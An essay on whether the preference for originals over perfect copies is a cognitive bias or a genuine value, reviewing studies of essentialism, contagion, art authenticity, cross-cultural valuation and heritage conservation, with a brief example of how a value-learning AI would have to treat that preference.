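# Is preferring originals to perfect copies a bias to correct or a value for AI to respect?

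## What is at issue when someone prefers an original to a perfect copy?

Many people prefer an original object to a copy, even when they believe the copy is exact. Collectors pay more for a painting than for a reproduction nobody can tell from it, and a family that keeps a dead parent's watch would usually refuse to trade it for a new one of the same model. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have studied this preference, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. The disagreement now matters in practice because engineers are building AI systems that infer what people want and act on it, and these systems will have to treat the preference either as a mistake or as something to respect.

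Suppose a machine scans a wedding ring that its owner has worn for thirty years and builds a second ring that matches it atom for atom, including the scratches and the engraving. Someone truthfully tells the owner which ring is which, and she wants the first one. The second ring is a perfect duplicate, meaning a copy that matches the original in every present physical respect and differs only in its history. Only the first ring was on her hand at the wedding. No such machine exists, but psychologists have staged a pretend one for preschoolers. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) reports that most children with a beloved blanket or toy would not even let it be put in the machine.

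The owner cannot point to any present difference between the two rings, such as the slightly inaccurate engraving an ordinary copy might have. Her preference must come from the past, from how other people will treat the two rings, from her own feelings, or from something she thinks the machine missed.

### Psychological essentialism

Many psychologists explain such preferences through psychological essentialism, the intuitive belief that things have a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are. Medin and Ortony set out the idea in *Psychological essentialism* (1989), and the developmental psychologist Susan Gelman has spent some forty years testing it in children. In *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004), Gelman describes an essence as an underlying reality that nobody can observe directly, that gives a thing its identity and causes the features its kind has in common. On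 this view, a tiger's essence is whatever produces its stripes and ferocity, rather than those features themselves.

This is a claim about how people think, and someone can accept it while denying that essences exist. Gelman herself denies that essences exist for species, which evolve and whose members vary, or for social groups such as castes.

The belief also tends to include little about what the essence is. Medin and Ortony wrote that adults "act as if their concepts contain essence placeholders", meaning that a person assumes something makes a tiger a tiger without specifying what. When people have to say what it is, they mostly defer to zoologists or to future research, according to an encyclopedia entry by Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017). A chemist who says that water is H2O does have a specific essence in mind, but a child can be sure that boys and girls differ deep down and have no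 idea how.

Because people cannot say what the essence is, researchers have to detect belief in it indirectly. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman compares this to detecting a planet around another star from its pull on the star. In a typical test, a child hears about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit. The researcher then asks whether it will want carrots or a banana, and whether it will hop or climb. By the age of four or five, children tend to choose carrots and hopping, which suggests they believe something inside the rabbit determines these traits from birth.

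An owner who is certain that the duplicate ring lacks something, but cannot say what, looks a lot like someone with a placeholder for a hidden essence. This is weak evidence, though, because many people would struggle to explain why their wedding matters to them, and nobody infers from this that they believe in a hidden substance. Research on kinds faces a similar doubt. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that children's answers may show only that they expect a causal law to give members of a kind certain shared features, without any extra ingredient. Gelman thinks this alternative probably falls short for children aged four and over, but grants that the evidence that children believe in essences is indirect.

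### From kinds of thing to one particular thing

The rabbit test concerns category essentialism, which is essentialism about kinds such as species, genders or races. The ring's owner already knows that the duplicate is a gold ring, but she cares which ring it is.

Gelman and Echelbarger distinguish an essence, which is inborn and shared by every member of a natural category, from a history, which one object acquires over time. Cups and tables have histories but nothing like a tiger's inner nature. The plain white bag that Neil Armstrong used on the Apollo 11 mission looks almost like trash, and it is exciting only because it went to the moon. Like an essence, though, a history is hard to see and hard to remove, and people sometimes credit it with causal power, as when believers expect a sacred object to heal them.

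Are these likenesses enough to make tracking an object's history a form of essentialism? In a 2013 article on artifacts, Gelman argued for extending the concept to individual objects, such as the *Mona Lisa*, which is authentic because of its provenance, or a tattered blanket kept since childhood. She acknowledged significant differences from essentialism about natural kinds. Newman (2016), in *An Essentialist Account of Authenticity*, draws a closer connection, proposing that people judge an object authentic to the extent that it embodies or reflects an essence they value.

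Essentialism about kinds leads people into errors, such as false beliefs about race and genetics. If the owner's preference comes from the same habit of thought, those errors are some reason to distrust it. They are hardly any reason if the preference resembles that habit only in concerning something invisible, because many ordinary facts about objects are invisible but still matter, such as who owns a stolen apple.

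### Four things that could lie behind the choice

The owner's choice does not show why she made it. She might believe that the first ring contains something the machine failed to copy. A preference that depends on such a belief is essence-based. The best-studied example is a contagion belief, the belief that contact with a person leaves some special quality of that person in an object. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, compared this explanation with others for the appeal of celebrities' possessions and concluded that contagion was the critical factor, though market demand played some part. If the special quality is supposed to be physical, the belief is false, because the machine copied every atom, including traces of skin and sweat. A believer could say instead that the quality is not physical. No scan could rule that out, but there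 is no good evidence for it, and the case for calling the belief false would then rest only on that lack of evidence.

She might also believe nothing false, and prefer this ring because it, unlike the copy, was at the wedding. A history-based preference is a preference for an original because of what truly happened to it, with no belief in a hidden ingredient. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, observes that people often value things simply for their historical properties and assume that such things are irreplaceable. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, proposes that a thing has irreplaceable value when its value depends on properties that no new object can acquire. For example, artists can perhaps paint better ceilings than the Sistine Chapel's, but no new ceiling can be one that Michelangelo painted.

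On Bradford's account, an object has irreplaceable value only if its unique history grounds some further property that makes it good, such as being an antique or showing great talent. A dirty penny also has a unique path through space and time, but nobody mourns its loss. Her account covers objects that give everyone a reason to preserve them. She sets aside what she calls personal irreplaceable value, which a four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator has for the child's parent; other people have reason to protect the drawing only for the parent's sake. A wedding ring's value is also personal in this sense. Bradford also assumes that irreplaceable value exists, so her analysis shows that the owner could coherently prefer the original, but not that the preference is a good one.

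Someone might also prefer the first ring for practical reasons. It may fetch a higher price, or serve as evidence in a dispute over an inheritance. The evidential reason is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory would find the same wear and traces on both rings, and anyone who knew how the duplicate was made could learn almost as much from it. The duplicate does lack an unbroken chain of custody. Resale value doesn't fully explain the preference either, since a buyer who pays extra for the original must either want it for some other reason or expect that a later buyer will.

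Finally, she may have no theory and no use for the ring, and simply want that one. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), Grau explores this kind of attachment through an example in which a close friend leaves for a distant planet forever and an exact duplicate, with the same body and mind, takes over her life here. Grau thinks most of us would find the swap disturbing. He uses "unique value" for the value people place on something when they are reluctant to accept even an exact duplicate in its place. He argues that valuing something this way need not rest on the mistaken belief that duplication is impossible, because a person could become convinced that it is possible and feel just as before.

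Grau writes mainly about people, and his argument needs further support before it applies to jewelry. A friend might be hurt to learn that someone would happily accept a replacement for her, but a ring has no feelings to hurt. Still, people do become attached to unremarkable objects. Bradford mentions the philosopher Jerry Cohen's favorite eraser, the kind of thing that often has no value apart from its owner's attachment.

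One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what news ought to change the owner's mind.

| What lies behind the choice | News that should weaken it | News that should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a hidden ingredient | Contact with her husband left nothing in the gold that the machine did not copy | Both rings would sell for the same price |
| True belief about history | The "original" on the table was never at the wedding | Contact leaves no residue |
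| Instrumental reason | Buyers and courts will treat the rings alike | Contact leaves no residue |
| Bare attachment | Perhaps none, though the feeling may fade | Any of the above |

The cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose a jeweler secretly replaced the woman's ring with a copy a week after the wedding. The copy wasn't at the ceremony, but she has worn it through thirty years of marriage, so a preference based purely on history could reasonably give her grounds to favor either ring. She may also care about what happened on the day and half believe that her husband's touch is still in the metal. It would then be useful to ask how much of her preference would remain without that half-belief.

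### Bias, value and what an AI would do with the difference

Here, a bias is a pattern in someone's judgment or choices that their own values or good reasons do not support. A value is something they care about in its own right and use to judge whether things are going well. Psychologists often use "bias" more loosely. Gelman, for example, calls essentialism a cognitive bias and in the same chapter credits it with encouraging people to search for hidden structure, as scientists do. So a preference that grew out of a cognitive bias in Gelman's sense may or may not be a bias in the stricter sense.

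An essence-based preference is the clearest candidate for a bias. The owner wants the ring because she believes it contains something that it does not, so her own aim gives her no reason to prefer it. An instrumental preference is sensible but shallow, because paying her the difference in price would fully compensate her for having the copy instead. A history-based preference involves no factual error, so anyone who calls it a bias has to defend a claim about values, that history is a bad reason to care about a ring.

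Bare attachment is harder to classify, because her values might not support it, or it might itself be one of them. In a related puzzle, psychologists still argue about how to interpret the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more when they own them.

Whether the preference is a bias or a value matters for value learning, which means building an AI that infers what people value from their choices, words or feedback and acts on it. Suppose a household AI of this kind can use the duplicating machine, and the ring falls down a drain. If the owner's preference for the original is a bias, the system should offer her a duplicate, explain why nothing is missing from it and save her the plumber's bill. If the preference is a value, the system should call the plumber. Mistaking a value for a bias would lead the system to override something she cares about in an attempt to help her,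 while the opposite mistake would lead it to spend her money preserving a difference that does not exist. The system could not tell which it was dealing with just by watching her refuse a swap, since she might refuse for any of the four reasons.

Philosophers have two tools for distinguishing a bias from a value. One is idealization, which means asking what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. In the ring example, the question is which ring the owner would take if she understood exactly what the machine did and what contact does and does not leave behind. Theorists disagree about which conditions count as improvements.

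Reflective endorsement means continuing to stand by a preference after examining it and its causes. The owner could do this by reading about contagion beliefs, considering whether she holds one, and noticing whether she still wants the first ring. The two tests can give different results. An owner who remains convinced that her husband's touch survives in the gold may sincerely endorse her preference after examining it, but might still give it up if she knew all the facts.

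## What makes people prefer originals?

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people prefer originals because they believe in a hidden ingredient or for some other reason. Most of the experiments used works of art, where an original can be worth millions more than a copy.

Researchers have concentrated on three explanations. The performance explanation, which the philosopher Denis Dutton championed, is that people judge even a painting as the end point of something an artist did. Copying a picture is usually a lesser feat than inventing it, so people value the copy less however good it looks. The contagion explanation, extended to art from celebrities' possessions, is that people value an original because the artist touched it. The uniqueness explanation is that people value originals because there is only one of each.

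Contagion is the only one of these explanations in which people believe the original contains something hidden. People who admire the artist's performance are responding to something that really happened, and people who value scarcity are responding to how few originals exist. Evidence for contagion therefore strengthens the case that the preference is an error, while evidence for performance weakens it.

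### Copied bridges and hand-shaped bronzes

In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) tried to separate these explanations in five experiments. Participants read hypothetical scenarios in which someone duplicates an original object. The researchers varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came about.

*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and the other half heard that one artist had deliberately copied the other's painting. Everyone heard that only one of each painting existed. The first group gave the two paintings similar values, while the second group valued the copy especially low and the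 original especially high.

Participants gave the copy a low value because of how it came to be painted. Scarcity and touch can't explain the low value, because each painting was one of a kind and each artist had handled his own canvas. The first painting's higher value is harder to explain, since both groups heard the same thing about how its artist made it. Perhaps it seemed more original next to a copy, or perhaps participants reasoned that a painting worth copying must be in demand, in which case they were thinking about the market.

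The evidence for contagion comes from experiments that varied the artist's contact with the work. In one experiment described in *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013), participants judged an authorized reproduction by the artist's assistant to be substantially less valuable than one by the artist himself. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of touch, because the artist's own reproduction is also his own performance.

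In their final experiment, Newman and Bloom had 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture, either in a very hands-on way or mostly with machinery. Newman says they held the total effort constant. Participants valued the sculpture much more highly when the sculptor had worked on it by hand, but hands-on work mattered far less for the furniture.

They also varied the number of sculptures. *The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020) quotes their finding that the effect of contact was "much larger" when there was one original than when there were a hundred. This might mean that people imagine an artist's essence spreading thin across a large edition. But ordinary pricing would produce the same result, because collectors who like bronzes to be handmade will bid more for that feature when only one of them can have it.

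The furniture result is also hard to explain by contagion. If touch leaves something of the maker behind, a craftsman's hands should leave as much as a sculptor's. A defender can reply that people only want the essence of someone they admire, and that they admire artists more. But the sculptor's touch may matter because she makes decisions as she shapes the surface, settling details she would otherwise leave to a machine. Holding total effort constant does not control for those decisions.

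In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) argue that people value an artwork highly when they think its creator controlled how a personal expression took material form in that one object. Their example is *Soda Can*, a marble sculpture of an empty can by Robin Antar. Suppose an artist makes clay models and has a machine carve them in marble, perhaps never touching the marble herself. On their theory, if she makes three different models and the machine carves each one once, all three sculptures keep their value. If she makes only one model and the machine carves it three times, the value drops because three objects repeat a single expression.

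In six experiments, Kreuzbauer and colleagues had people rate objects that differed in how they were made and in whether a person or software had supplied the design. These differences affected ratings of objects with a symbolic meaning, such as art, but not of objects that people valued for their function or looks. The researchers concluded that touch, scarcity and creative performance could not explain the effect.

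If Kreuzbauer and colleagues are right, much of the apparent evidence for contagion is evidence that people care who controlled how an object was made. Someone can care about that without any false belief. The researchers' deeper explanation is less convincing as a reason to prefer originals. They suggest that people value such objects because they seem to offer a look into another person's mind, but a perfect duplicate of *Soda Can* would offer the same look. The researchers themselves point out that a poster of Picasso's *Guernica* can call up the same thoughts about the artist and the bombing as the painting does.

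### Ruling out guesses about price

In their experiments on bridges and bronzes, Newman and Bloom asked participants for monetary values. Liao and colleagues object that the answers may be estimates of what other people would pay, since even someone who doesn't care about originals knows that a copy sells for less.

The street artist Banksy once had a vendor sell his canvases in New York without telling anyone whose they were. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*, the vendor took four hours to sell the first two, at $30 each, although each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. A passerby who knew they were Banksy's would have had reason to buy them all for their resale value, even without any feelings about the artist.

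Studies that ask about something other than price avoid this problem. In 2014, George Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith asked students whether a copy was still the same object. The students read about an object that had burned in a fire and an exact duplicate from the same mold. The researchers called the object a tool in half of the scenarios and a sculpture in the other half. According to an account the National Arts Program carries, students overwhelmingly said that the duplicate tool was the same object and that the duplicate sculpture was not.

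LabRoots (2014) also reports a second experiment, about a damaged painting and an identical replacement. People were more likely to deny that the replacement was the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself. In earlier studies, people tended to say that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a hammer is the same hammer, but that such a copy of a person is someone else. The researchers concluded that people think about artworks more as they think about people.

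This is good evidence that people keep track of which sculpture they have, but weaker evidence that they believe it has an essence. The second tool is also a different object, so the students' answer about the sculpture was the more literal one. They probably called the tool the same because it would do the same job. Newman, Bartels and Smith did take the idea of an essence fairly seriously. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* quotes them wondering whether there is "a limited quantity of the essence" to go around.

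The philosopher Jesse Prinz and his colleague Angelika Seidel asked people to imagine that a fire had destroyed the *Mona Lisa*, but that there was a perfect copy which even experts could not tell from the original. Given the choice of seeing the copy or the ashes, 80% chose the ashes. Prinz reported the result in a magazine essay, *How Wonder Works*, and Konzen repeats it in *Authenticity and Wonder*.

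The respondents were choosing what to look at, so they had no reason to guess at a price. The ashes preserve none of the composition or brushwork, only some of the matter that Leonardo touched, which seems to support contagion. But they are also the remains of a very famous object, and people travel to see ruins for the same reason. Some respondents may simply have been curious, since pictures of the *Mona Lisa* are everywhere and its ashes would be a novelty. A follow-up could have asked people to choose between the copy and the ashes of a painting that Leonardo owned but did not paint. If touch explains the preference, those ashes should attract people too, at least if he handled the painting often.

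### Does a tapestry contain Grayson Perry?

Liao and colleagues also avoided prices in their study, and they ran half of it in front of real art, a set of six tapestries by the British artist Grayson Perry on show at Temple Newsam House in Leeds. Perry had designed the tapestries in Photoshop. A Belgian workshop then wove eight identical copies of each design on computer-operated looms, taking about five hours per tapestry.

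In a booklet, 286 adult visitors marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each tapestry was "of high artistic quality". They then used the same scale for three statements about contagion, including "Each tapestry contains the true essence of Grayson Perry", and three about whether the tapestries were rare, scarce and unique. About half read about the looms and the eight copies before giving any ratings, and the rest read about them at the end.

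Liao and colleagues hoped the early information would change what visitors believed about essence and uniqueness, so they could test whether those beliefs affect judgments of quality, but the beliefs hardly changed. Visitors who read the information first averaged 4.90 on the essence statements, against 5.19 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages for uniqueness were 4.97 and 5.36. The exhibition already displayed the same facts in smaller print, and some visitors turned back to earlier pages against instructions.

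The researchers therefore pooled all the visitors and tested whether those with stronger beliefs gave higher ratings. For essence, they did. A one-unit rise in the belief score went with an estimated 0.236 rise in the quality rating (95% confidence interval 0.116 to 0.355). For uniqueness, the estimated rise was only 0.077, with an interval from just below zero to 0.195.

Liao and colleagues repeated the study online with 199 people in the United States, who saw the tapestries on a screen. The estimate for essence was almost the same, at 0.231, but the estimate for uniqueness changed to 0.412. The early information again did not change people's beliefs. They warn against drawing strong conclusions about uniqueness, partly because the museum visitors had much more experience of art than the online group. Belief in essence did not matter more to people who thought the tapestries were unique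 in either group, so neither study reproduced the combined effect that Newman and Bloom found.

Since the information changed so little, these results are correlations, and the ratings could have influenced the answers about essence. Visitors rated the tapestries first, and someone who has just given six tapestries high marks will probably also agree that they have a "special aura".

Visitors also probably did not mean their answers literally. Liao and colleagues define contagion as a belief about physical contact, but their three statements do not mention it. Perry did not weave the tapestries, yet even the visitors who had just read about the Belgian looms leaned, on average, towards agreeing that his essence was in the cloth. They may have meant that the tapestries, with titles like *The Adoration of the Cage Fighters* and *The Upper Class at Bay*, were characteristic of Perry.

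People often say such things metaphorically. A woman might say that there is a lot of her grandmother in an old letter without believing that any part of her grandmother is in the ink. She would say the same of a photocopy, which distinguishes the metaphor from a literal belief. In the metaphorical sense, a perfect duplicate of a tapestry contains as much of Perry as the original does. So if people who agree with the statement mean it metaphorically, their agreement doesn't explain why they would prefer the original, let alone show that the preference rests on an error. A participant's comment to Newman, Bartels and Smith that an artist had "poured his heart and soul into" a painting is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that something of the artist is literally in the paint, or that he worked hard and cared about the result.

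### Sweaters, bones and blankets

Some people seem to believe in something close to literal contagion. In a reply to Paul Bloom in the Boston Review, one writer uses the example of the last polystyrene cup that Elvis Presley drank from, and thinks that many people, though not all, value such a cup for more than its history. To show this, an experiment has to change the supposed residue while keeping the history the same.

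Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people say they would not wear a sweater that Hitler had touched. In a 2014 study, Newman and Bloom asked people to bid for a celebrity's sweater. If the sweater was going to be sterilized first, people bid substantially less when they liked the celebrity and more when they didn't. Sterilizing a sweater does not change who wore it, so a person who cared only about its past would have little reason to change the bid. The change in bids is better evidence of an essence-based preference than anything in the art studies, but it isn't conclusive, because a fan may want the actual smell and sweat, which a perfect duplicate would also have.

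But there is also plenty of evidence that people prefer originals when touch has little or nothing to do with it. People don't value a dinosaur bone for who has handled it, for example. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, which compares Americans with Indians, the American participants gave a dinosaur bone an average value of 84 and an identical duplicate 44. They gave a moon rock 80 and its duplicate 49. Indian participants also valued both originals well above the duplicates.

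Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as a sculpture, is a similar example from art. Prinz (2013), in *Wonder Works*, observes that viewers care whether they are seeing a version Duchamp commissioned or a copy made without his involvement. Prinz admits that he reveres the artist's hand when he visits museums, but the difference between these urinals is whether Duchamp authorized them.

The newest evidence concerns pictures made with AI. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, reviews studies in which people rated identical works as less creative, intentional and authentic when they believed a machine had made them. The maker of an image on a screen has not touched it, so contact is an unlikely explanation. Dolese thinks viewers try to reconstruct a human creative performance behind a work and rate it lower when they cannot. Her paper proposes a theory and hypotheses for others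 to test. The studies she reviews bear only indirectly on duplicates because they compare human makers with machines, and a copy of a person's painting still has a human performance behind it.

None of these objects is much like a wedding ring, which matters to its owner and hardly to anyone else. The closest are the blankets and soft toys in the pretend copying machine experiment that Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom published in 2008. Children were less willing to accept a duplicate of something they were deeply attached to than a duplicate of an ordinary favorite toy. In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but did not prefer the original of another kind of valuable object.

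Children this young are unlikely to be thinking about resale. They can also keep track of an individual object's past. Gelman and Echelbarger describe a study in which four- and five-year-olds saw two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls, only one of which had been in the room while they drew a picture. The children said the other doll did not know what they had drawn. Such a child could want the Queen's own cup simply because she used it, but might also imagine that something of her is still on it.

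Contagion poorly explains why a child refuses a replacement for a loved blanket. No famous person has touched the blanket, so any essence in it would have to come from the child or the family, and the child can refuse a replacement without having a theory about that.

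## Do people in different cultures value originals alike?

Researchers have mostly asked North Americans about perfect duplicates, so the preference for originals could be specific to their culture. *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, the 2014 study that included the dinosaur bone and the moon rock, tested this by comparing Americans with Indians. Nathalia Gjersoe, George Newman, Vladimir Chituc and Bruce Hood suspected that Americans would care more about objects connected with particular people, because American society puts more weight on individuals and their uniqueness.

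They recruited 241 adults, about half from each country, through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Participants imagined that physicists had built a machine that copies any object exactly. Each person considered either a famous artist's painting with a stated market value of $1 million or one of three objects valued at $10,000: a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Participants estimated what the original and the copy were worth, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the answers into a score out of 100.

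| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans scored the original sweater 50 points above its copy. The Indian gap was 11 points, small enough to be due to chance. Indians did reliably prefer the original painting, but by much less than Americans did. For the bone and the moon rock, the countries did not differ significantly. But the American gap for the bone was about 12 points wider than the Indian one, and a study with only about thirty people behind each figure in the table could easily miss a real difference that large.

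Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that Indians attach less value to things associated with particular individuals. That conclusion fits the results for the sweater better than those for the painting. Indians showed a smaller gap between the original painting and its copy, mostly because they scored the copy 18 points higher than Americans did. They scored the original only 6 points lower. Perhaps they gave copies more credit for being useful. A copied painting can still decorate a wall and a copied sweater can keep someone warm, but a copied moon rock has little use.

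The researchers repeated the study with 609 people. They replaced Kennedy with each participant's favorite living celebrity, in case Indians did not know or care about him, and priced every original at $10,000. This time Indian respondents valued the original sweater more than the copy, though the difference was smaller than among Americans. The other results followed the same pattern as in the first study. The first study probably found no reliable preference for the original sweater among Indians because its sample was small or because it used Kennedy.

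The second study asked only about money, which again raises the possibility that people were guessing what others would pay. An auctioneer had told the researchers that demand for memorabilia was weaker in Eastern countries, and Indian respondents may have known that. A dollar also buys more in India, but the researchers reply that this should have affected the bones and moon rocks too, which seems right. A harder objection to answer is that they compared two countries, which differ in income, religion and much else, and inferred individualism from nationality without measuring it in each person. People who do paid tasks online may not be typical of either country.

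### Stronger contagion beliefs, smaller premiums

Evidence cited by Gjersoe and colleagues suggests that Indians hold contagion beliefs more strongly than Americans, the opposite of what we might expect if those beliefs explain why people pay extra for a celebrity's sweater. Hejmadi, Rozin and Siegal found that Hindu children of four and five were more sensitive to physical and spiritual contamination than American children, and more likely to think it survives cleaning. Meyer and colleagues asked adults about transplants from morally good and bad donors. Americans worried only about internal organs such as a heart, while Indians also worried about skin grafts and even pacemakers.

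Hood suggests an answer in *How does the psychology of ownership differ between Western and Eastern cultures?* (2014), an article for The Psychologist. He thinks that contagion beliefs in Eastern cultures mainly concern harmful contact, as in the caste system. Someone can believe that a stranger's touch pollutes food without believing that a film star's touch improves a sweater. Hood's explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to ask Indians and Americans to value a sweater that a hated person had worn. If Hood is right, Indians should mark it down more than Americans do.

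Whether or not Hood is right, the strength of people's contagion beliefs does not by itself determine how much they value a celebrity's possessions. They must also admire the celebrity, or care about owning something from someone's life. Still, those who pay the most might not pay as much without a false belief about residue.

### Shrines, temples and rebuilt cities

Conservation practice offers another kind of evidence, since communities have spent large sums over centuries on keeping some buildings and replacing others. The best-known example of replacement is the Ise Shrine in Japan. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, the shrine's rebuilding ceremony was first held in 690. It normally takes place every twenty years, though war once interrupted it for more than a century. A tenth-century legal code required "all new materials". Carpenters now rebuild more than sixty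 structures over eight years, and craftsmen remake 1,576 vestments and sacred treasures. Priests then move the deity into the new sanctuary, and workers demolish the old one. The next transfer is due in October 2033.

The identity of the shrine at Ise depends on its form, craft, place and use, not on old timber. Worshippers there still distinguish originals from copies. If a theme park built an exact replica from the same cypress, nobody would have transferred the deity to it, and worshippers would presumably not accept it as the shrine. They identify the shrine by an unbroken line of ceremonies, which is a kind of history. A skeptic could add that the deity is a very clear example of a hidden ingredient.

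Ise is also unusual within Japan. Brumann, in *How to Be Authentic in the UNESCO World Heritage System*, complains that books on conservation often attribute the practice to Japanese temples and shrines in general, when fewer than a dozen Shinto shrines follow it. At Hôryûji, a temple complex near Nara with wooden buildings from the seventh and eighth centuries, conservators have taken buildings apart, replaced damaged pieces and put them back together. They replace as little as they can. Brumann thinks this differs only in degree from how Europeans look after cathedrals, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to building in wood.

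Wood rots and burns, so conservators of timber buildings tend to rely less on original material and more on form, building methods, place and continued use. In *Understanding Authenticity in Chinese Cultural Heritage*, Hein and Foster reject a simple contrast between East and West, though they compare the new beams and fresh paint of the Forbidden City in Beijing with the bare, broken marble of the Parthenon. A few miles from the Forbidden City are the ruins of the Old Summer Palace, which British and French troops looted and destroyed in the Second Opium War. Nobody has restored them, and signs there describe what the troops did. Chinese scholars were also arguing by the Tang period, more than a thousand years ago, over who had really painted works signed with famous names.

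International rules began with a stricter view. A conference in Venice drew up ICOMOS's *International Charter for the Conservation and Restoration of Monuments and Sites* (1964), usually known as the Venice Charter. ICOMOS is an international body of conservation experts that advises UNESCO. Under the charter, restorers must respect original material, including what later periods added, and stop where conjecture begins. Any unavoidable new work must be distinguishable from the old. At archaeological sites, restorers may reassemble fallen pieces but not build replacements. Material therefore matters most, and form matters chiefly as the shape of the surviving material. By Brumann's count, 19 of the 23 drafters were European.

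UNESCO's World Heritage Committee soon made an exception to its authenticity test. In 1980 it added the historic center of Warsaw to the World Heritage List, although more than 85 percent of the center was a reconstruction of what the Nazis had destroyed. An ICOMOS expert had suggested that the Committee could justify this "on grounds, not of Art but of History". The center would have failed the test as a copy of prewar Warsaw, but it is the original monument to the city's postwar rebuilding.

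Hôryûji caused a longer argument because some European experts doubted that repeatedly repaired timber buildings were authentic. Japan hosted a conference on the question, where 45 participants drafted ICOMOS's *The NARA document on authenticity* (1994). They wrote that people cannot judge authenticity by fixed criteria and should judge a site within the culture it belongs to. Form, material, use, technique, location and "spirit and feeling" may all count. A Japanese participant told Brumann that the Europeans and Americans there seemed almost disappointed to learn how similar Japanese conservation was to their own.

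*Nara + 20*, adopted at a second meeting in Nara in 2014, goes further. It defines authenticity as "a culturally contingent quality" that a place, an object or a practice can have, for example by evoking a group's sense of identity. It also recommends that experts review their judgments periodically and involve everyone with a stake in a site, since values change and communities disagree. On this view, what makes a rebuilt temple authentic could differ between two groups who worship there, or between one generation and the next.

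These documents are weak evidence of what ordinary people prefer, because experts negotiated them. The Committee's decisions are even weaker evidence, since Brumann attributes many of them to lobbying. He also finds that delegates have cited the Nara Document more often for romantic European restorations, such as the walls of Carcassonne, than for the timber and earthen buildings it was meant to help.

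### Which boat is the original?

Much of the argument over buildings is about what counts as the original, which is a separate question from whether originals matter. Philosophers know it as the Ship of Theseus puzzle. If someone replaces a ship's planks one by one, then builds a second ship from the old planks, both ships have a claim to be the original.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, presented a version of the puzzle to 2,722 people in 22 locations across Europe, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. In their story, John has replaced every plank of Drifter, a rowboat he built thirty years ago, and has just used the old planks to build a second boat from the same plans. Participants had to say which boat was Drifter. The researchers analyzed the answers of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension check.

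Overall, 64% chose the repaired boat. The figure was 82% in Italy but 50% in Mongolia, and respondents in Spain, Britain and Indonesia were also close to evenly split. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71% chose the boat made from the original planks. So did 63% of Bedouin respondents in Israel, but there were only 38 of them, so the result could be chance. The published test statistics imply that about 70% chose the repaired boat in both the United States and Japan, and about 64% in India. These similar figures do not fit well with the idea that Westerners identify objects by their material and Asians by their form.

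Rose and colleagues do not treat the minority answer as an error. People who gave it were about as confident as everyone else, averaging 79 out of 100. It also persisted among people who did well on a three-question test of whether they check their first impulse. Of those who got every question wrong, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those who got every question right. The researchers infer that people everywhere have two criteria for sameness, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and weigh them differently. *Two Ships of Theseus* reports an objection from Marta Campdelacreu and colleagues, who point out that the data show disagreement between people but not that any one person feels torn.

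The study did not test which boat people would rather own. An Italian who thinks the repaired boat is Drifter and a Nasa respondent who thinks the old planks are Drifter might both refuse a new replica. In that case, both would care about the boat's history while disagreeing about which object has it.

### Does variation show that someone is mistaken?

Cultural differences might seem to show that preferring originals is an error. If originals really were better, people everywhere would presumably notice. But Americans and Indians give different answers about a sweater, so their answers may reflect upbringing more than anything about the sweater.

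The evidence shows too little variation to support this argument. In the replication, people in both countries valued the originals above the copies across the four objects, though they differed in how much. The philosopher Joshua Knobe similarly argues that philosophical intuitions in general are surprisingly robust, even in studies that find statistically significant differences between demographic groups.

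But if the differences are large and culture explains them, then people learn the preference, or at least learn how strong it should be. Hood mentions research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who own very little and do not show the endowment effect. People also learn to like particular foods and to be loyal to particular towns. A woman from Naples who would hate to see the city replaced by a replica has not made a mistake just because someone in Osaka wouldn't mind. Indifference is learned too, so if upbringing discredits the Americans' extra attachment to a celebrity's sweater, it equally discredits the Indians' weaker attachment and gives no reason to correct one group rather than the other.

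Disagreement is more worrying when a preference depends on a claim that is either true or false for everyone. If one fan believes that Kennedy left some special quality in the wool and another denies it, one of them is wrong. But their disagreement doesn't show which one, and the lack of evidence for such a quality would count just as much against the belief if everyone shared it.

Variation also makes a single standard for all cultures harder to defend. A conservator who held that a building is authentic only if it keeps its original material would have to explain what the priests at Ise get wrong. The owner of the wedding ring doesn't have to explain anyone else's practice, because she can want her own ring without thinking that others should share her preference.

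The agreement about moon rocks is evidence against the idea that only Americans care where a rock has been. It doesn't prove that the preference is sound, since the two cultures could both be mistaken.

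## Does explaining where the preference came from discredit it?

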